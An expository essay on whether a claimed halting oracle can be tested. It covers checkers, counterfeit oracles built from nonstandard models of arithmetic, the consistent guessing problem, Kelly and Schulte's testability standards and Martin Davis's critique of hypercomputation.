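Disguises work because the halting problem contains a lot of repetition. Boris Trakhtenbrot introduced a general notion of this, called autoreducibility. A set is autoreducible if a program can work out whether any x belongs to it by asking only whether other things belong. *Infinitely-Often Autoreducible Sets*, by Beigel, Fortnow and Stephan, explains that the halting problem is autoreducible. So is the problem of whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes the formula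 true. A program can set one of the formula's variables to false, then to true, and ask whether each of the two resulting formulas is satisfiable. The original is satisfiable if and only if at least one of them is.

Some uncomputable sets are not autoreducible. A random set is one example, so the observer could not use a general rule to recompute every answer of a coin-tossing box from its other answers. Trakhtenbrot also constructed examples in RE.

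If a problem is autoreducible, the answer to one question can be recomputed from the answers to other questions, and the result is right if those other answers are right. If the device's own answer differs from the recomputed one, at least one of the device's answers is wrong. If the two agree, both can still be wrong, as can happen with a device that always answers "halts".

### Program checkers

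Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a stricter kind of check for ordinary software. A program checker receives an input x, questions the program about x and other inputs, and reports "correct" or "incorrect". The definition, as given by Mori and Itoh, in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, has two conditions:

- If the program is right on every input, the checker reports "correct" with probability at least 2/3, whatever x is.
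- If the program is wrong on x, the checker reports "incorrect" with probability at least 2/3, whatever the program does on other inputs.

The probabilities come from the checker's own coin tosses, so repeating the check and taking the majority verdict makes a mistake very unlikely. Unlike an autoreduction, a checker must catch a wrong answer on x even if the program's other answers are wrong in ways that are consistent with it. But the verdict "correct" only supports the answer on x. If the program is right on x and wrong elsewhere, the definition allows either verdict.

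Mori and Itoh also assume that the program is static, meaning that its answer depends only on the current question. An observer cannot be sure of this with a black box, because the device could store its previous answers and adjust later ones to fit them. Asking the questions in a different order after a restart might expose this, provided the restart clears the device's memory.

The halting problem has no checker. Blum and Kannan's checkers must run in polynomial time, but no checker would work even if it were allowed any finite amount of time. Suppose one existed. The observer could then confirm that p never halts without the device, by going through all finite tables of answers that include "p never halts" and using each table in place of the device. For each table, the observer could calculate how often the checker would report "correct" by going through the checker's possible coin tosses.

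If p never halts, some table of true answers makes the checker report "correct" more than half the time. If p halts, no table in the search can do this, because each one contains a false answer about p that the checker has to catch. Searching for a table that passes would therefore confirm every true "never halts" answer with ordinary computation, which is impossible. Interactive proofs, covered later, relax some of these conditions.

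### Errors that the checks catch and miss

The checks catch different kinds of faulty device, as the following examples show.

| Faulty device | What it can pass | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "halts" | All disguises, delays and and/or combinations | A program that people have proved never halts |
| Always answers "never halts" | All disguises, delays and and/or combinations | Any program that the observer has seen halt |
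| Tosses a fixed coin for each program text | A few questions, by luck | Disguises or a test set |
| Runs each program for a billion steps, then answers "never halts" | The whole five-state test set | A long delay in front of a program that halts |
| Gives a wrong answer for one program text only | Any check that doesn't involve that program | A disguise of that program |
| Gives wrong answers for a program and everything related to it, all in agreement | All comparisons between those answers | Possibly a run, a halting time or a proof, but no comparison |

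Whether an observer can catch the device that is wrong about only one text depends heavily on which questions they ask. There are infinitely many programs, and the other answers may not reveal which one to ask about.

Asking more questions does not expose errors that are consistent with each other. A device could answer "halts" for the search for contradictions in ZFC, for every disguised version of that search, and for p-or-q whenever p is the search. If ZFC is consistent, the answers about the search and its disguised versions are false, and so is the answer about p-or-q whenever q never halts, but these answers do not conflict. Questions about *when* the search stops are harder to answer consistently. The device would have to answer that the search does not stop within a thousand steps, a million steps, or any other number the observer can reach, while still answering that it stops.

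## Could a false oracle pass every check?

A *counterfeit oracle* is a device that gives some wrong answers about halting but passes the checks applied to it. An ordinary computer much faster than the observer's can serve as one, but an observer with unlimited patience will eventually catch it. Another kind answers as if there were extra whole numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. It may never be caught, but no ordinary computer can produce its answers.

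### A computer that simulates for longer

The previous section described a device that runs each program for a billion steps and then answers "never halts". Suppose the visitors' box does the same with a much larger limit, N steps, and gives the halting time whenever a program stops within that limit. Every halting time it gives will be correct, and the box will be wrong only about programs that halt after step N. If N is 10^60 and the observer's laboratory can run only 10^30 steps, no run in the laboratory will contradict the box.

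A delay would still expose this box, because a program that counts to 2↑↑↑5 and then stops obviously halts, even though nobody could run it to the end. A more careful counterfeiter would therefore make the box also search for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which covers addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Before falling back on "never halts", the improved box checks every PA proof of up to N symbols for one that settles the question. If PA is sound, the box is now wrong only about programs that halt after more than N steps and have no PA proof of N symbols or fewer that they halt.

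As Davis argued in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, finite data cannot distinguish a computable sequence from an uncomputable one. But the improved box will eventually give a wrong answer. The idealised observer can dovetail all the programs that the box has labelled "never halts" and wait for one to stop. One of them must stop, because otherwise the box would solve the halting problem by ordinary computation, which is impossible.

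The observer cannot work out how long this will take, even if they know the box's software is at most n bits long. N can be enormous and still have a short description, as 2↑↑↑5 does. The largest number an n-bit program can print before halting grows faster than any computable function of n, for the same reason the busy beaver values do. A counterfeiter can use such a number as N, so no deadline computed from n is late enough to expose every such box.

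### Numbers larger than every ordinary number

The second counterfeit makes the opposite mistake and answers "halts" for some programs that run forever. This counterfeit is possible because the axioms of PA don't single out the numbers people have in mind when they use those axioms.

The axioms of PA are true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they are also true of other structures. We can show this by adding a new name c to PA, together with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on without end. A proof of a contradiction from these axioms would be finite, so it could use only finitely many of the new ones, say those up to c > 1,000. But the ordinary number 1,001 satisfies all of those, so no such proof exists if PA is consistent. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of axioms of this kind is true of some structure, called a model. In a model of the extended axioms,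 c is a *nonstandard number*, larger than every ordinary number. It still behaves like a number in every way that PA can prove. For example, it is either odd or even, and there is a number just before it.

Let k be a program that searches for a contradiction in PA and halts if it finds one. If PA is consistent, k runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove that it does. We can then add "k halts" to PA as an axiom without creating a contradiction, because a contradiction would give a PA proof that k never halts. In the blog post *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* (2011), Aaronson calls such a system a "self-hating theory", since it is consistent but asserts its own inconsistency.

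Since PA with this extra axiom is consistent, it has a model, and in that model k halts at some step s. This s must be nonstandard, because for any ordinary number n, PA can prove by calculation that k is still running after n steps.

The false oracle answers every question according to what holds in this model. It answers "halts" for k, and an observer who asks for more detail will find nothing wrong.

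| What the observer asks about | What the counterfeit answers | Why this exposes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether k halts within a million steps | It does not, and the same goes for any other number the observer names | The answer is true |
| The halting time, s | One digit after another, without end | So far, the output looks like part of a very long number |
| The remainder when s is divided by 10 | The same as the last digit of s | PA's theorems about division also hold for s |
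| The contradiction that k found | A proof ending in 0 = 1, in which every part the observer inspects follows the rules | The proof has nonstandard length, so the observer never sees all of it |

An observer can use a halting time to expose a false "halts" only if the device finishes printing that time. If the digits keep coming, the observer has to decide whether the printing will ever stop, and waiting cannot show that it won't. Asking for the number of digits first does not help, because that number is also nonstandard, as is the number of digits in that number, however many times the observer repeats the question. If any of these numbers were standard, the halting time s would be standard too.

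The counterfeit also passes the checks that compare its answers with one another. If a program halts, the record of its run can serve as a PA proof that it halts, so it also halts in the model, and the device gives the correct halting time. If PA proves that a program never halts, it never halts in the model either. PA can prove the rules for p-or-q, for p-and-q and for counting halting programs, so the counterfeit's answers satisfy those rules. It can be wrong only about programs that never halt but that PA cannot prove run forever.

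### The consistent guessing problem

The visitors could not produce this second counterfeit with an ordinary computer, however fast. The reason is a problem that Aaronson defines in the same post, the *consistent guessing problem*. It concerns programs that answer "yes" or "no" if they stop. Given such a program M, the task is as follows:

- If M outputs "yes", answer "yes".
- If M outputs "no", answer "no".
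- If M runs forever, answer either "yes" or "no", but do answer.

A device that always does this is a consistent guessing oracle, also called an arbitration oracle. The task looks easier than the halting problem, because any answer will do for a program that never stops. But no program can perform it. Suppose that a program P could. A programmer could then write another program, Q, which works like this:

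1. Q takes the text of a program M as its input.
2. Q uses P to predict what M outputs when given its own text.
3. Q outputs the opposite of the prediction.

Q always stops, because P always answers. When Q runs on its own text, P must therefore predict its output correctly. But Q outputs the opposite of what P predicts, so P cannot exist. Aaronson set this proof as an exam question.

Aaronson used the problem to prove Rosser's theorem, a 1936 strengthening of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. One of his readers pointed out that Kleene's 1967 textbook has essentially the same argument. Suppose a formal system with checkable proofs could describe Turing machines, contained no contradictions, and proved or disproved every statement. A program could then search for a proof or a disproof of "M outputs yes" and answer accordingly. It would always find one or the other, and it would never be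 wrong about an M that stops, since a false claim about a finished run would contradict the record of that run. The program would therefore solve the consistent guessing problem, which no program can do, so no such system exists. The argument only requires the system to be consistent, not sound.

The nonstandard counterfeit also gives a definite answer to every question about arithmetic and never contradicts itself. A program that could reproduce its answers would solve the consistent guessing problem too.

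In fact, the device does not have to answer questions about all of arithmetic. Suppose it only answers "halts" or "never halts", and that its answers forever agree with two kinds of evidence. It answers "halts" for every program that stops, and "never halts" for every program that PA proves will not. An observer could use this device to guess the output of any yes/no program M. The observer writes a program, M*, that runs M, stops if M outputs "yes", and goes into an endless loop if M outputs "no". The observer then asks the device about M*:

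- If M outputs "yes", M* halts. The device answers "halts", and the observer guesses "yes".
- If M outputs "no", M* enters the loop, and PA can prove this by following the run up to that point. The device answers "never halts", and the observer guesses "no".
- If M runs forever, the device may answer either way, and either guess is acceptable.

So the device, with a few lines of ordinary code, solves the consistent guessing problem, and therefore cannot be an ordinary computer. Equivalently, any ordinary computer that is presented as a halting oracle and always answers will eventually contradict either a completed run or a PA proof. An observer who compares the device's answers with all runs and all PA proofs, one by one, will find the conflict after some finite time. If no conflict ever occurs, the device computes something uncomputable. The observer can never know that none will occur,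 and even if they did, they could not conclude that the device decides halting.

### Why some guessing oracles cannot decide halting

The halting oracle from the first section, which has one answer reversed, needs only a one-line correction to decide halting. Could a more sophisticated program decide halting using a consistent guessing oracle?

Some guessing oracles make it easy to solve the halting problem. Suppose an oracle always answers "no" for programs that never stop. To find out whether p halts, the observer asks it about a program that runs p and then outputs "yes". The oracle answers "yes" if p halts and "no" if it doesn't. A reader's comment on Aaronson's post turned this into a puzzle about a traveller at a crossroads who meets three guessing oracles. For programs that never stop, one always answers "yes", one always answers "no", and one answers arbitrarily. An oracle's answers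 for these programs, which can be either "yes" or "no", could also contain the solutions to the halting problem in some agreed code.

But the definition does not guarantee any such pattern. In the comments, Aaronson asked whether consistent guessing is as hard as halting. Andy Drucker sketched a proof that it is easier, then withdrew the sketch because he had overlooked a case in which a program consulting the oracle runs forever. He later posted a corrected argument for a stronger result than Aaronson had asked about, that for any uncomputable problem, there is a consistent guessing oracle that does not help to solve it. Another reader traced this result to a 1972 paper by Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare, which also contains the *low basis theorem*.

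The low basis theorem is about infinite trees of yes/no choices. To apply it to consistent guessing, we list all the yes/no programs in order, so that a branch of length n is a list of guesses about the first n programs. We discard the branch if running those programs for n steps each shows that a guess is wrong. An ordinary program can do this test, and the surviving branches form a tree. Any infinite path through the tree is a consistent guessing oracle, because a wrong guess about a program that stops would eventually have ended the path.

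We already know that no ordinary program can follow such a path forever. According to the low basis theorem, though, at least one infinite path is *low*. This means that a halting oracle can decide whether any program that consults the path's guesses will stop. The proof considers all programs that consult guesses, one after another, and narrows the tree as it goes:

1. Take the first of these programs, and keep only the branches whose guesses have not yet led it to stop.
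2. If the remaining tree is infinite, continue with that tree. The program will never stop on any path through it.
3. If the remaining tree is finite, go back to the tree from before step 1. The program stops on every infinite path through it.
4. Repeat this with the next program.

We can use a halting oracle to choose between steps 2 and 3, because a program that examines longer and longer branches will stop if the tree runs out. At least one path survives all the narrowing. From a record of our choices, we can tell whether each program stops when it consults that path.

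A low path cannot decide halting. If it could, any program that needs a halting oracle could use the low path instead. Since the path is low, a halting oracle could decide whether each of these programs halts. It would then decide halting for programs that consult a halting oracle, which is impossible, as the first section explained. So at least one consistent guessing oracle is strictly weaker than a halting oracle, and no program can use it to decide halting.

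The same theorem applies to the second counterfeit. The branches can be lists of true/false verdicts on statements of arithmetic instead of guesses about programs. Each list starts by marking "k halts" true, and a branch ends when a contradiction can be derived from it and PA within a given number of steps. A low path through this tree is a counterfeit that answers "halts" for k, never contradicts PA and is too weak to decide halting.

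### The most that yes/no answers can expose

The observer can refute some claims about uncomputable devices with a finite computation whenever those claims are false. One such claim is "this device is a consistent guessing oracle". If it is false, the device has given the wrong answer for some program that halts, and the observer can run that program and see the error. The observer can't always refute a false claim that "this device decides halting", because if the device wrongly says that a program halts, the observer may never find out.

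Are there stronger claims that the observer could fully test? If the observer reasons with PA and the device gives only yes/no answers, the following argument shows that consistent guessing is the limit. Take any property that can be stated in the language of PA, such as deciding halting, or deciding the harder question of whether a program prints infinitely many digits. Assume that PA does not rule out a device with this property. Someone who has a consistent guessing oracle can then build an impostor:

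1. Start with the axioms of PA and add an axiom stating that a device called O has the property.
2. Go through all statements about numbers and O in a fixed order. For each statement, write a program that searches for a proof or a disproof of it from the axioms and the verdicts reached so far. The program outputs "yes" if it finds a proof and "no" if it finds a disproof.
3. Ask the guessing oracle about this program, and adopt its answer as the verdict on the statement.
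4. When the observer asks O a question, continue until there is a verdict on "O answers yes to this question", and give that answer.

If the earlier verdicts already prove or disprove a statement, the program stops and the guessing oracle has to answer correctly. If they do neither, the program runs forever and the oracle may give either verdict, since both are consistent with the earlier ones. All its verdicts are therefore consistent with PA and with the claim that O has the property, so an observer who reasons with PA will never refute that claim.

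The impostor consists of ordinary code and a guessing oracle, so it is no more powerful than that oracle. If the builder uses a low oracle, the impostor cannot decide halting, but this observer will never discover that, however many questions they ask. The argument depends on the device giving yes/no answers. If the observer could rely on it to finish writing any number they ask for, they could fully test much stronger claims, as the next section explains.

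Already having a trusted consistent guessing oracle of their own might help the observer, but it does not guarantee that they could expose the impostor. The construction above can treat the observer's oracle and the impostor as a single device and produce the answers of both, so that they never contradict each other.

This argument assumes that whoever builds the impostor also controls the observer's oracle. If the two are independent, the observer may catch a false answer by luck. Suppose the device answers "halts" for k, and the observer asks their own oracle about a version of k that outputs "yes" when it finds a contradiction. If the oracle answers "no", then k cannot halt, because the oracle would have to answer "yes" if it did, so the device is wrong. If the oracle answers "yes", the observer has learned nothing, since the oracle may answer either way about a program that never stops.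 The observer could be sure of catching the error only with an oracle that always answered "no" for programs that never stop, and that oracle would already decide halting.

### Stronger axioms and simpler explanations

An observer can expose more wrong answers by using stronger axioms than PA, but any fixed, consistent system whose axioms a program can list has an impostor that it can't expose. ZFC, for example, proves that PA is consistent, so an observer who accepts ZFC can reject the answer "halts" for k at once. The counterfeiter can then build a new impostor from ZFC by the same construction. This impostor will agree with every ZFC proof, but it may still answer "halts" for the 215-state machine that searches for contradictions in ZF.

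A second objection is that scientists prefer simple theories among those they have failed to refute. The theory that the box decides halting is simple and fits everything the observer has seen, whereas the rival explanation needs both a guessing oracle and a procedure for faking the answers. According to this objection, it is reasonable to believe the simpler theory.

The reply to this uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that halves a theory's weight for each additional bit in its description. The standard method considers only computable theories. If it also allowed uncomputable ones, the genuine halting oracle would probably start with more weight than the impostor, but only by a constant factor that depends on the lengths of the two descriptions. The observer would lean towards one theory without having refuted the other.

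A constant factor can still be very large. If the impostor takes 500 more bits to describe, the genuine oracle starts with 2^500 times as much weight, and most people would consider that enough. But this advantage comes entirely from the lengths of the descriptions, so it would be the same if the observer had never asked the device anything. Simplicity also gives less protection against the box that simulates each program for N steps, because that box has a short description too, even when N is so large that no one could watch a program run for longer.

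According to the reply, refutation also depends on assumptions. An observer who refutes an answer by running a program relies on their memory of what the device answered, and running a program cannot test that memory.

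## Can the claim to decide halting be tested with unlimited time?

The observer can't count on refuting a false claim to decide halting. Refutation requires the observer to correctly announce the error at some definite time. An observer with unlimited time could try to meet a weaker standard by eventually reaching the right verdict, without ever knowing that they have reached it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) illustrates this with an ornithologist who examines ravens one by one to find out whether all of them are black. She says "yes" until she sees a raven of another colour, and "no" from then on. Her answer is right from the start if no such raven ever turns up, and otherwise from the moment one does. Either way she settles on the right answer, but while she is saying "yes" she can't know whether she will have to change it. The entry quotes William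 James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer.

### Six standards for a test

*The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions* (Kelly and Schulte, 1995) turned this idea into exact standards. They apply to a hypothesis whose truth depends only on an endless stream of observations. For the visitors' device, the stream consists of its answers about program 0, program 1, program 2 and so on. Asking in another order wouldn't help, since every question comes up eventually. A test is a program that reads the stream one observation at a time and, after each one, outputs 1 for "true", 0 for "false" or a question mark for no verdict.

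- A test *verifies with certainty* if it eventually outputs 1, after nothing but question marks, when the hypothesis is true, and never does so when it is false.
- A test *refutes with certainty* if it eventually outputs 0, after nothing but question marks, when the hypothesis is false, and never does so when it is true.
- A test *verifies in the limit* if its outputs settle on 1 when the hypothesis is true, and don't settle on 1 when it is false.
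- A test *refutes in the limit* if its outputs settle on 0 when the hypothesis is false, and don't settle on 0 when it is true.

A test *decides* the hypothesis if it both verifies and refutes it, either with certainty or in the limit. The ornithologist decides in the limit whether all ravens are black. A test must work for every possible stream. For a single stream the task would be trivial, because some program outputs the right verdict without looking at the data.

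Putnam (1965), in *Trial and error predicates and the solution to a problem of Mostowski*, applied a similar standard to mathematical questions. He let a machine change its answer any finite number of times, as long as its last answer was correct, even if no one could tell which answer was last. By this standard, an ordinary computer can decide halting. It answers "never halts" while a program is running and changes its answer to "halts" if the program stops. Kelly (2003), in *Uncomputability*, recommended approaching uncomputable problems this way, as scientists approach the problem of induction, and described the result as a kind of "hyper-computability" that needs only classical machines.

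The observer can't test the device in the limit by comparing its answers with the computer's changing ones, even though the comparison eventually settles for any one program. At every stage, some halting programs have not stopped yet, and the computer still answers "never halts" for those. A genuine oracle will therefore always disagree with the computer about some programs, and the observer can't tell these disagreements from real errors.

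### Counting the quantifiers

The standards a test can meet depend on how the hypothesis can be written, a result Kelly and Schulte credit to E. M. Gold and Putnam. To apply it, we write the hypothesis as a series of quantifiers ("for all" and "there is") followed by a condition that a program can check.

| Form of the hypothesis | What some test can do |
|---|---|
| There is an x such that … | Verify it with certainty |
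| For all x, … | Refute it with certainty |
| There is an x such that for all y, … | Verify it in the limit |
| For all x there is a y such that … | Refute it in the limit |

Neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind count as one, because a program can search through pairs of numbers as easily as through single numbers. A program can meet one of these standards exactly when the hypothesis can be written in the corresponding form. If a hypothesis can be written in both two-quantifier forms, some test decides it in the limit. For questions about numbers, this is called the Limit Lemma, which *On the arithmetical complexity of models* (2025) attributes to Shoenfield.

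The claim that a device multiplies correctly needs only one kind of quantifier: for all x and y, the device's answer is the product of x and y. The claim to decide halting needs two. For every program p, one of the following has to hold:

- The device answers "halts" for p, and there is a time t by which p has stopped.
- The device answers "never halts" for p, and p is still running at every time s.

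With the quantifiers moved to the front, the claim becomes: for all p and s there is a t such that either the device answers "halts" and p has stopped by step t, or it answers "never halts" and p is still running after step s. A program can check everything after "such that". The claim therefore has the form "for all … there is …", and some test refutes it in the limit. One such test works like this:

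1. Record the device's answers as they arrive, and dovetail all the programs they concern.
2. If a program stops that the device labelled "never halts", output 0 from then on.
3. Otherwise, watch the earliest program that the device labelled "halts" and that has not stopped yet. Output 1 once when it stops, and then watch the next one. Output 0 at all other times.

If the device has wrongly answered "never halts", the program eventually stops and the test then outputs 0 forever. If the device has wrongly answered "halts", the test eventually waits for a program that never stops, and it also outputs 0 forever. If the device decides halting, every program the test waits for will stop, so the test outputs 1 infinitely many times.

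This test is of little use to an observer with a genuine oracle, because its verdict keeps switching between 0 and 1. After a long series of zeros, the observer also can't tell whether the test is stuck or the program it is monitoring takes a long time.

### Why no test settles on "true"

When the answers are yes or no, even a cleverer test cannot verify the claim to decide halting in the limit by settling on 1 for a genuine oracle. This follows from a general theorem that Kelly and Schulte proved about hypotheses that predict every observation, where each observation has only finitely many possible values. If some program verifies such a hypothesis in the limit, then some program can compute all of its predictions. The claim predicts a definite answer for every program, and no ordinary program can compute all of those answers.

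The proof shows how to turn a test into a program that decides halting. Suppose a test V settled on 1 for the genuine halting answers and for no other stream. Then there is some stage N after which V always outputs 1 when it reads the genuine answers. A program could use V to find out whether p halts:

1. List every possible sequence of answers that is just long enough to include an answer about p. There are only finitely many.
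2. Extend each sequence in every possible way, one answer at a time, and run V on the extensions. Abandon an extension if V outputs anything other than 1 after stage N.
3. Stop when all the surviving extensions begin with the same sequence from step 1, and read off its answer about p.

The correct answers always survive, and every wrong sequence eventually dies out. Suppose instead that a wrong sequence had surviving extensions of every length. These extensions would form an infinite tree with at most two branches at each point, and by König's lemma such a tree contains an infinite path. V would output 1 at every stage after N on this path, and so would settle on 1 for a stream containing a wrong answer, which we assumed it never does. The program therefore always reaches the end of step 3 with the correct answer about p. Since no program decides halting, V cannot exist. The argument doesn't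 require anyone to know N, because N is a single number and some program has it built in.

Using probabilities instead of verdicts does not help, because no program can assign the device's claim a probability that approaches 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Kelly and Schulte point out that a programmer could turn such a program into a test that decides the claim in the limit, by outputting 1 whenever the probability is above one half and 0 otherwise, and no such test exists.

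Kelly and Schulte mention that every Bayesian, who starts with some probabilities and updates them by the rules of probability, converges to the truth except on a set of streams that had probability zero to begin with. But if a program can compute the starting probabilities, the genuine halting answers are in that set, because a program could compute any single stream whose starting probability was above zero, and no program can compute the genuine answers. The observer would therefore have given a genuine oracle's answers probability zero before asking it anything.

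### The comparison with multiplication

No test can verify with certainty that a device multiplies correctly either. Someone could feed a proposed test correct products until it outputs 1, and then feed it a wrong product. Kelly and Schulte name this argument after the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who objected that reviewing only some cases is unreliable and reviewing all of them is impossible. The argument applies even to tests that no computer could carry out.

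The observer can still test the claim to multiply much better than the claim to decide halting, because they can compute any product and so will notice any error. If they say "true" until they find an error and "false" afterwards, they will settle on the right verdict. The table compares the two claims and adds two others for contrast.

| Claim about the device | Verifiable with certainty | Refutable with certainty | Verifiable in the limit | Refutable in the limit |
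|---|---|---|---|---|
| It multiplies correctly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It multiplies correctly with finitely many exceptions | No | No | Yes | No |
| It decides halting, with yes/no answers | No | No | No | Yes |
| It is a consistent guessing oracle | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Davis's argument from finite records, in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, rules out certainty about a multiplier as well as a hypercomputer. A stronger reason to treat the two differently is that an observer can eventually settle on "true" for a genuine multiplier, but has no method for doing so for a machine that genuinely decides halting.

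The claim that allows finitely many exceptions has the opposite pattern to the claim about halting. A test that outputs 0 once for each wrong product and 1 otherwise will settle on 1 if the errors end. But no test can refute the claim in the limit, as an argument in Kelly and Schulte's notes shows. Suppose a device gives a correct product whenever the test has just output 0, and a wrong one otherwise. If the test settles on 0, the errors end, so the claim is true and the test is wrong. If the test doesn't settle on 0, the device makes infinitely many errors, so the claim is false and the test has failed to refute it.

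A test can settle on "true" for the consistent guessing oracle in the last row, even though the oracle is uncomputable. The theorem does not rule this out, because the claim to be a guessing oracle predicts nothing about programs that never stop. For claims like this, with yes/no answers, Kelly and Schulte prove the weaker result that if a program can refute the claim with certainty, then finite computation can confirm that the claim makes a given prediction whenever it does. The guessing claim meets this requirement because it only predicts the outputs of programs that stop, which the observer can run. The claim to decide halting does not meet it, because it also predicts "never halts" answers, and no single method can confirm all of those.

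### Answers that can be any whole number

The proof about V relied on listing all the possible answers, which is impossible if each answer can be any whole number. Suppose the device gives the step at which a program stops instead of just answering "halts". The claim then becomes that, for all p and s, either the device gives a number and p stops at exactly that step, or it answers "never halts" and p is still running after step s. The device's number replaces "there is a time t", so only "for all" remains in the claim. If the claim is false, a test can therefore refute it with certainty by running the programs.

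Jessica Taylor began with devices of this kind, before turning to yes/no answers in *On the falsifiability of hypercomputation, part 2*. The method also works for much harder problems than halting. For the question from the first section, whether a program prints infinitely many digits, the observer can ask the device for numbers:

- If the device answers "infinitely many", the observer picks any n and asks for the step by which the program has printed n digits. If the program prints only finitely many digits, this check will fail for some n.
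- If the device answers "finitely many", it has to name an n such that the program never prints an nth digit. If this is false, the observer will eventually see the program print that digit.

The observer can require the device to name a number wherever its answer asserts that one exists, for any fixed number of quantifiers. This leaves a series of "for all" statements, and a counterexample to any of them exposes an error. According to Taylor, claims at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies problems by their alternating quantifiers, are falsifiable in this setting.

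Kelly and Schulte used the same idea to build an even more extreme example. They describe a theory that a computer can refute with certainty, although no computer can work out its predictions, even in the limit. Refuting a theory by computer therefore does not always require working out its predictions and comparing them with the data.

Kelly and Schulte begin with a stream of yes/no answers that encodes the truth or falsity of every statement of arithmetic, however many quantifiers it has. A program can work out the simplest answers, and simple rules determine the rest from the answers for simpler statements. For example, "there is a number k with a certain property" is true if and only if some particular number has that property. Taken together, the rules have the form "for all … there is …", so a test can refute them in the limit but cannot verify them. Kelly and Schulte then attach to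 each answer the smallest number that its rule requires to exist. This removes "there is", so a program can refute the resulting theory with certainty.

The program that does this sometimes needs later data to judge earlier answers. Suppose the stream answers that some number has a property, and the attached number points to 1,000. If the entry about 1,000 comes much later in the stream, the program can't detect an error in the early answer until it reaches that entry. Kelly and Schulte prove that every computable test of this theory must sometimes detect a contradiction late.

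This is a problem for Bayesians, because the rules of probability require them to give a theory probability zero as soon as the data contradict it. Kelly and Schulte show that no Bayesian method definable in arithmetic, including many that no computer could carry out, approaches the right verdict on this theory for every stream. Yet a fairly short program can refute the theory with certainty. Kelly and Schulte conclude that it is an open question whether Bayesian methods help or hinder the search for truth.

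### Receiving a number one bit at a time

Taylor's result assumes that each number arrives complete. Vanessa Kosoy objected that real observers can receive only finitely many bits at a time, and Taylor accepts in *On the falsifiability of hypercomputation, part 2* that this objection is important. The nonstandard counterfeit exploits this limit by printing the digits of a halting time forever.

One of Kelly and Schulte's proofs makes the difficulty precise with a code that writes a number in binary and adds a bit after each digit, 0 if more digits follow and 1 if the number is complete. The number 6, which is 110 in binary, becomes 1 0 1 0 0 1. An observer who receives these bits must also consider whether every number ends, because the device's claim now includes the statement that for every answer there is a position where the end marker appears. Reporting the halting time had removed a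 "there is" from the claim, but this code adds one back, so the observer can again refute the claim only in the limit.

A different code would not solve the problem. Each bit has only two possible values, so the theorem about V applies. If the device must give exact halting times in a fixed code, its claim predicts every bit, and a program that could compute those bits could decide halting. So no test can verify the claim, even in the limit. The results of Taylor and of Kelly and Schulte about whole numbers are still correct, but they rely on treating a complete number as a single observation. An observer who receives a complete number has learned that it ends, which no finite number of bits from an unfinished number could show.

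A device that multiplies doesn't cause this problem, even if it sends its answers bit by bit. The observer can work out how long the product should be, and will notice if the device sends more bits than that. No ordinary program can compute such a limit for halting times.

Printing each answer on a single sheet of paper would not help either. If the observer can distinguish only finitely many marks and positions on the sheet, it can hold only finitely many different answers, and most halting times would not fit. Kelly and Schulte leave open whether any hypothesis of real scientific interest behaves like their theory with whole-number observations. If the observer assumes that the device always finishes every number it starts, which no amount of waiting could refute, they can test its halting times by the same standards of success as a multiplier's products.

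## What did Martin Davis argue, and what are the replies?

Davis returned to the subject of his 1958 visitors more than forty years later. By then the philosopher Jack Copeland and others had coined the word "hypercomputation" and turned the search for such machines into a small field. Davis attacked the field in "The Myth of Hypercomputation", a chapter in Teuscher's collection *Alan Turing* (2004), and again two years later in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*. Calvert, Harizanov and colleagues point out in *In Memory of Martin Davis* (2024) that the second paper introduced a special journal issue on hypercomputation. Chow named his mailing-list post after the chapter, and Davis joined the long argument that followed on the list.

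Davis had no objection to uncomputability as a branch of mathematics. Logicians had studied it since the 1940s, and he thought the newcomers had ignored their work and replaced the "non" in "non-computable" with "hyper". He objected to the idea that a physical device might compute such functions, and he relied mainly on these premises:

1. No accepted physical theory gives anyone access to infinitely precise quantities.
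2. The proposed hypercomputers produce uncomputable outputs only because their designers assumed uncomputable inputs.
3. Nobody can observe more than finitely many outputs.

He concluded that people who believe in hypercomputers have the burden of proof, and that even a genuine one would be hard to recognise.

### Infinitely precise numbers

One of the designs Davis criticised was a neural network, a system of simple units that pass weighted signals to each other. According to Calvert and colleagues, if the weights are rational numbers (fractions), the network can recognise the computable sets. If the weights can be any real numbers, it can recognise any set of whole numbers, including the set of programs that halt.

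Suppose one weight in a neural network is a number whose binary digits record which programs halt. A network that holds this weight exactly can determine whether any given program halts by shifting the digits until it reaches the right one and reading it. But whoever chose the weight had already put the answers into it. As Davis pointed out, Turing had shown long before that a machine with access to an oracle can compute whatever the oracle supplies.

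Physics also offers no way to set or read such a weight. Reading its 1,000th binary digit would require accuracy to about 300 decimal places. If the network is accurate only up to some fixed digit, an ordinary program that stores the digits up to that point can produce the same results.

In a message that Chow quotes, Shipman considered whether nature could contain an uncomputable number that no designer put there. He argued that the number would have to be definable, so that people knew which mathematical questions they could answer from its digits. ZFC would determine only finitely many of the digits, so more precise measurements would reveal mathematical truths that ZFC cannot prove.

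This would answer the complaint about assumed inputs, but not the one about precision, since every extra binary digit requires twice the accuracy. The observer would also need to know that the physical constant is the number in question. Kurur (2004), in *Re: The Myth of Hypercomputation*, asked how anyone could check a theory that predicted a constant equal to Omega. Experimenters could compare their measurements with the few digits of Omega that mathematicians know, but would have no way to check the digits after those.

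### Uncomputable results from computable rules

The premise about inputs does not fit every proposal. An ordinary program can interleave the steps of all programs and print the number of each one that stops. It receives no uncomputable input, yet the complete list it would print if it ran forever is an uncomputable set. Cooper, in *Definability as Hypercomputational Effect*, makes a similar point against the classical view, though he admits that examples of this kind seem to need infinite time.

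Some designs would use the curved spacetime around a black hole to supply that time. A comment in *Can somebody explain this to me?*, an online discussion of physics and hypercomputation, points out that such a device would not require uncomputable laws of physics. Davis knew about these designs and found the theoretical question interesting, but doubted that anybody could build a device that uses the effect.

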